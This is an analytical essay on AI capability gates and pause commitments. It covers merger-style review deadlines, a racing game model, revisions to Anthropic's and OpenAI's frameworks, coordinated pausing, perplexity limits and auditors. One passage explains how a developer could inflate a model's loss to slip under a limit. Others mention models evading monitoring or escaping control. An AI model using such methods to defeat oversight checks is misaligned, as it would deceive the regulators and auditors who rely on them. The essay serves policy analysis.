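AI develops much faster than government acts. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. A slow reviewer would add to the harm caused by delay. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a federal power to block models would be effective only to the extent that the testing agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

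American merger law offers one way to limit the delay. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but if they do nothing, the merger may proceed. They generally need a court order to block it. This gives companies certainty, but under a similar rule for AI, a dangerous model would be approved automatically if there were too few evaluators to review it in time.

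If a missed deadline counts as a refusal, however, Congress could stop AI releases by underfunding the agency. A law could instead set different defaults for different types of deployment. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could offer a hosted model to vetted users under monitoring, but could not open it to the public or release its weights. Developers would lose less from a slow decision, and officials could still reverse a mistake.

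The reviewer would also need to keep some details secret to avoid helping attackers or the developer's competitors. Neither concern justifies hiding the threshold, the standard of proof, or whether the model passed. A judge can examine the sensitive evidence privately. The agency can publish a redacted decision that explains which part of the safety case failed, so that other developers know what they have to fix.

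## Whether gates hold under competition

A company that sets a capability threshold years before any model can reach it gives up almost nothing at first, and it gains a reputation for caution and a clear goal for its safety staff. It has to hold back a model only when one crosses the threshold, and that model is probably the most valuable the company has built. By then the company has received most of the benefits of its promise, and a competitor may be close behind.

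### Two companies at the threshold

Suppose two companies have each built a model past the same threshold. Each can pause until its safeguards are ready or release the model now. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| The company races | 4 | 1 |

If the rival pauses, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better in both cases, so in this prisoner's dilemma both companies race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

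Now suppose someone imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races. Racing is then worth 2 if the rival pauses and −1 if the rival races, while pausing is still worth 3 and 0, so pausing is now the better choice whatever the rival does.

If the penalty is certain to be imposed, it only has to exceed 1 to have this effect. If racing might go undetected, the penalty has to be larger. A penalty of 2 is enough only when the chance of detection is above 50 percent. When that chance is 25 percent, the penalty must exceed 4, which is a lone racer's entire gain.

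Companies also face this choice again with each generation of models, which can help. Suppose that each company pauses as long as the other does, but races forever after the other has raced once. Racing then gains a company 1 point now and costs it 2 points in every later round. If each round matters *w* times as much as the one before it, pausing pays when:

2*w* ÷ (1 − *w*) ≥ 1, or *w* ≥ 1/3

Two companies that care about the future could both keep pausing without a regulator if each can see what the other does. A pause would matter most when one of them believes its next model will win the race outright, for instance by automating AI research, but the arrangement breaks down then because that company expects no later rounds of competition.

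The example exaggerates how much a company loses by pausing briefly. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called "a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run without any particular incident, and moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to alignment and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Companies will evidently pause alone for some weeks, but nobody has yet seen one do so for a year because a safety problem turned out to be hard.

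### How the promises to pause changed

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which GovAI describes as growing over time. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic lowered them, it had to argue to the US government for regulation. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be binding.

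Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, removed the promise to pause and separated the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to some safeguards whatever its competitors do, including at least its existing ASL-3 protections for models past its chemical and biological thresholds. It recommends stronger safeguards for the industry, such as security that could stop a state from stealing a model's weights, but does not promise to adopt them alone.

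Anthropic's main reason is the problem in the two-company example, that if it paused and others did not, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argues that no company could meet some of the old requirements alone, citing a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so they would be easy to reach, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

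The old policy also gave the company's staff an incentive to convince themselves that a model had not crossed a threshold, since crossing one could mean expensive safeguards or a halt.

GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a broken promise attracts far more attention than a report that describes a risk and then accepts it. They also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argued that if the real problem is that companies cannot act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed a law that would let the government block training runs.

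On balance they preferred the new policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. That is a reasonable defence of the revision, but also an admission that outsiders had little faith in the best-known promise of its kind.

The order in which companies act matters too. Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Two companies that both follow the old rule start with strong safeguards and have no reason to lower them, while two that follow the new rule may each wait for the other. Anthropic also promises to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable, but this helps only after a competitor has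 adopted them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies later built comparable filters against biological weapons. Competition seems to spread safeguards that place little burden on companies, but it is much less likely to spread rules that require them to stop.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

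In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework while deciding whether Astra had reached the top level. Much of the document dated back to 2023, according to Axios. OpenAI described the accompanying changes as a general tightening, with more monitoring during development and earlier security and alignment measures.

### Correcting a rule or moving the line

A company that learns its threshold was badly set should change it, but a company that wants to escape its threshold will also claim to have learned something. To tell the two apart, outsiders can check whether the stated reason concerns the danger or the burden of compliance, whether the old threshold was about to constrain a particular model, and whether the company made anything stricter in exchange.

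| Change | Reason given | Became weaker | Became stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024: a threshold for self-copying becomes a checkpoint | The ability described did not justify the stronger safeguards | The automatic response | Nothing beyond the promise of more testing |
| Anthropic, May 2025: the security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | The feared attacks need many users, not a theft | The standard for models past the weapons threshold | Nothing comparable |
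| Anthropic, February 2026: the pause promise goes | A lone pause would help less careful rivals | The promise to stop | Public reports on overall risk and published safety goals |
| OpenAI, August 2026: the framework is under revision | Models were reaching its highest levels | Nothing announced that month | Monitoring and earlier safeguards |

The 2024 change looks like an honest correction, because the reason for it concerned how dangerous the ability was. The May 2025 change had a plausible reason, but the timing was suspicious because Anthropic activated the standard for Opus 4 that month. OpenAI's revision was late, but the announced change was toward more caution.

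Version 3.0 is harder to judge because it made several changes at once. Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause, giving the downsides of pausing as the reason. It also removed a threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy kept only a higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Whatever its motives, Anthropic raised its threshold for automated research while its models were improving quickly. GovAI points out that Anthropic also no longer promises to make the affirmative case, though the company recommends that the industry make a similar one.

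The distinction would matter less if a company had to judge every model already in training by its old policy and could apply a looser one only to later models. The company could still correct mistakes in its policy, but loosening the policy would not help it deploy a model already in training.

### Marginal-risk exceptions

Marginal-risk arguments are sometimes right. If anyone can download a model that writes a certain kind of attack code, a company protects almost nobody by stopping its own hosted model from writing the same code. Anthropic made this argument about the bypass of Fable 5's filters.

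If every company justifies its releases by arguing that they add little to the existing risk, the total risk can keep rising. Suppose a company may release a model only if it raises the existing risk by no more than 10 percent. If each release adds the full 10 percent, the risk reaches 2.6 times its original level after ten releases (1.1¹⁰) and 6.7 times after twenty, even though every release passed the test. A fixed limit of 1.5 times the original risk would have blocked the fifth release.

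Safeguards can ratchet downward in the same way. Suppose three companies have safeguards that score 90, 70 and 40 out of 100, and the company at 40 releases a dangerous model. If the other two have exceptions like OpenAI's, they may lower their own safeguards as long as they stay above 40. Both could drop to 45 and still truthfully say they are more careful than the company that released the model. OpenAI's requirement that changes not meaningfully increase overall risk should limit the fall, but OpenAI itself judges whether a change meets it.

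The argument also fits some dangers better than others. A criminal who wants help with an attack needs only one capable model, so a second adds little. But each additional model increases the risk of loss of control. If each of ten models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one does so is 9.6 percent. Each company is still responsible for the risk its own model adds, even if the others deploy theirs.

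GovAI also points out that Anthropic's old exception would have given the company a strong incentive to find that its marginal risk, the risk it added, was small, because that finding would have let it avoid a promised pause. Version 3.0 reduces this incentive by requiring Anthropic's reports to estimate overall risk as well as marginal risk. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report when the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Publishing the overall estimate is the more useful change, because small increases in risk can add up unnoticed when each company reports only its own.

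An exception would be safer still if the company had to show that the competing model is available to the same people, has the same dangerous ability and is as easy to use. The company should also measure the increase from a fixed date, as companies already do when they compare their models with the tools of 2021 or 2023.

### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way out of the two-company problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

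1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The third step removes the disadvantage of pausing alone. A company that reports a dangerous result no longer falls from 3 to 0, because its rivals stop too.

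Alaga and Schuett describe four versions with increasingly strong enforcement. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire the same auditor and stop if any of their models fails, or face a legal duty to test and pause. In the voluntary version, the penalty for not pausing is damage to a company's reputation. A shared auditor makes violations more likely to be detected, and a law can both improve detection and impose a penalty.

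Antitrust law could be a major obstacle to agreements between companies to delay their products, because a joint delay may illegally restrict competition. A government could reduce that risk by approving the agreement or ordering the pause itself. OpenAI's *our principles* anticipates periods when the company must work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but contains no procedure for starting one.

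False alarms also do more harm when everyone stops. If five companies each have a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). A company that is behind might welcome a doubtful alarm that holds back the leader. The scheme therefore needs a quick, independent check of each alarm and a narrow definition of the work that must stop.

### A shared limit on prediction

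On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something close to a capability gate for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Altman and Brockman back perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki had suggested a week earlier. Constantin quotes OpenAI as calling perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

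Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. However, Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Without a checker or a penalty, the payoffs in the two-company example do not change.

Kaplan supports shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but objects to a limit based on pretraining loss, partly because that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. A comparison in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) shows how misleading such a limit could be.

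| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

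Kaplan also objects that a company could make its model's loss look worse without making the model much less useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Loss averages how badly the model predicts each piece of text, so one piece that the model considers impossible makes the average infinite. More subtly, a developer could take a model with a loss of 0.76 and make it predict one token in every thousand so badly that each of those tokens scores 100. This would raise the average by 0.1 to 0.86, so the model would look only slightly stronger than GPT-4.5 but be nearly as useful as before.

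Some evidence from Kaplan's own company supports his warning that a limit would push developers toward riskier reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company found flawed environments had contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed "perplexity and other measurements". He also acknowledged that loss doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. The comparison problem looks solvable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a common set of text for every company's models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, got similar results whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or mixed training data, which suggests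 the choice of text may not matter much.

Kaplan would add three measures: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers, but they bring back the difficulty Anthropic had with its own thresholds. Companies can argue for months about whether research has sped up, much longer than they could about a number on a common test. Loss is probably best used as a tripwire. Kaplan notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a low value could trigger a full assessment before the later stages of training begin.

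Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit prevented them from using those methods. If the limit were then lifted or broken, capabilities could jump almost to the level they would have reached without it. Thieves could also pass the unused methods to another developer. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well, which would be harder to enforce. They still think a limit on perplexity would do more good than harm, because it would gain time and create a standard that companies could improve.

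### Who would check

Every remedy depends on someone being able to tell whether a company has kept its word. For a pretraining limit, Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data and try to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. They admit that even good auditors may struggle to say what counts as cheating. For example, a company might change how it divides text into tokens for an ordinary technical reason and thereby raise the model's loss.

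Outside monitoring would not be enough. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. An inspector who counted chips and looked only for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed some of the most capable models in the world.

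Kaplan also proposes auditors inside the companies, who could check figures for models that outsiders cannot use. They could also confirm that a company is within a limit without publishing the figure, so competitors would learn less. Mowshowitz reports that Pachocki hesitated before publishing OpenAI's loss figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

The companies should not choose the limit alone, because the choice of measure affects who has to stop first. A limit on pretraining hurts a company that is ahead in pretraining, while a rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company was ahead when he called for a slowdown. That is a good reason to give the decision to someone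 who doesn't sell AI models, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

### What a gate on public release misses

A gate at public release leaves a company free to use its best model internally, and competition gives it a strong reason to do so. Suppose a company withholds a model from the public for six months, and the model makes its own researchers 50 percent more productive. If that translates fully into faster progress, the company makes nine months' progress in those six. The company looks cautious to the public, but its next model arrives sooner and the gap between what insiders and outsiders can use widens. Its rivals will expect it to use the model this way and will do the same with their own.

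*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones. Like any unilateral pause, the wait puts the company at a greater disadvantage if no competitor adopts it. Competitors also cannot see whether Anthropic observes the wait, so a mutual agreement would be hard to establish without inspectors.

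Open weights also undermine gates. Once any developer publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous ability, nobody can recall them, and every other developer can argue that its own hosted model adds little risk. If open models reach an ability nine months after the best hosted ones, a gate on the hosted ones delays wide access to it by at most nine months. That delay can help a lot if defenders use it, for example to repair software that the new models can break, but it helps much less if nobody is building a defence against the danger.

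A gate might not apply to developers in other countries. A country can refuse to let a foreign company sell a dangerous model to its citizens, but it can't stop the company from training one or releasing it elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the usual reason for not stopping alone, which is that authoritarian powers would end up with the technology. He also calls it reckless to build too fast.

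How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. A country whose companies are nine months ahead can pause for three months and still be six months ahead. Three such pauses would use up the whole lead if foreign developers kept moving at full speed. They might slow down, however, because developers who learn by copying the leader's released models make slower progress when the leader stops releasing them. A leader that pauses with poor security could lose its advantage faster than one that keeps going, because a thief can still take the weights of a withheld model. A pause therefore has to include protecting the weights, which is one of the two reasons Amodei delayed Anthropic's next training run.
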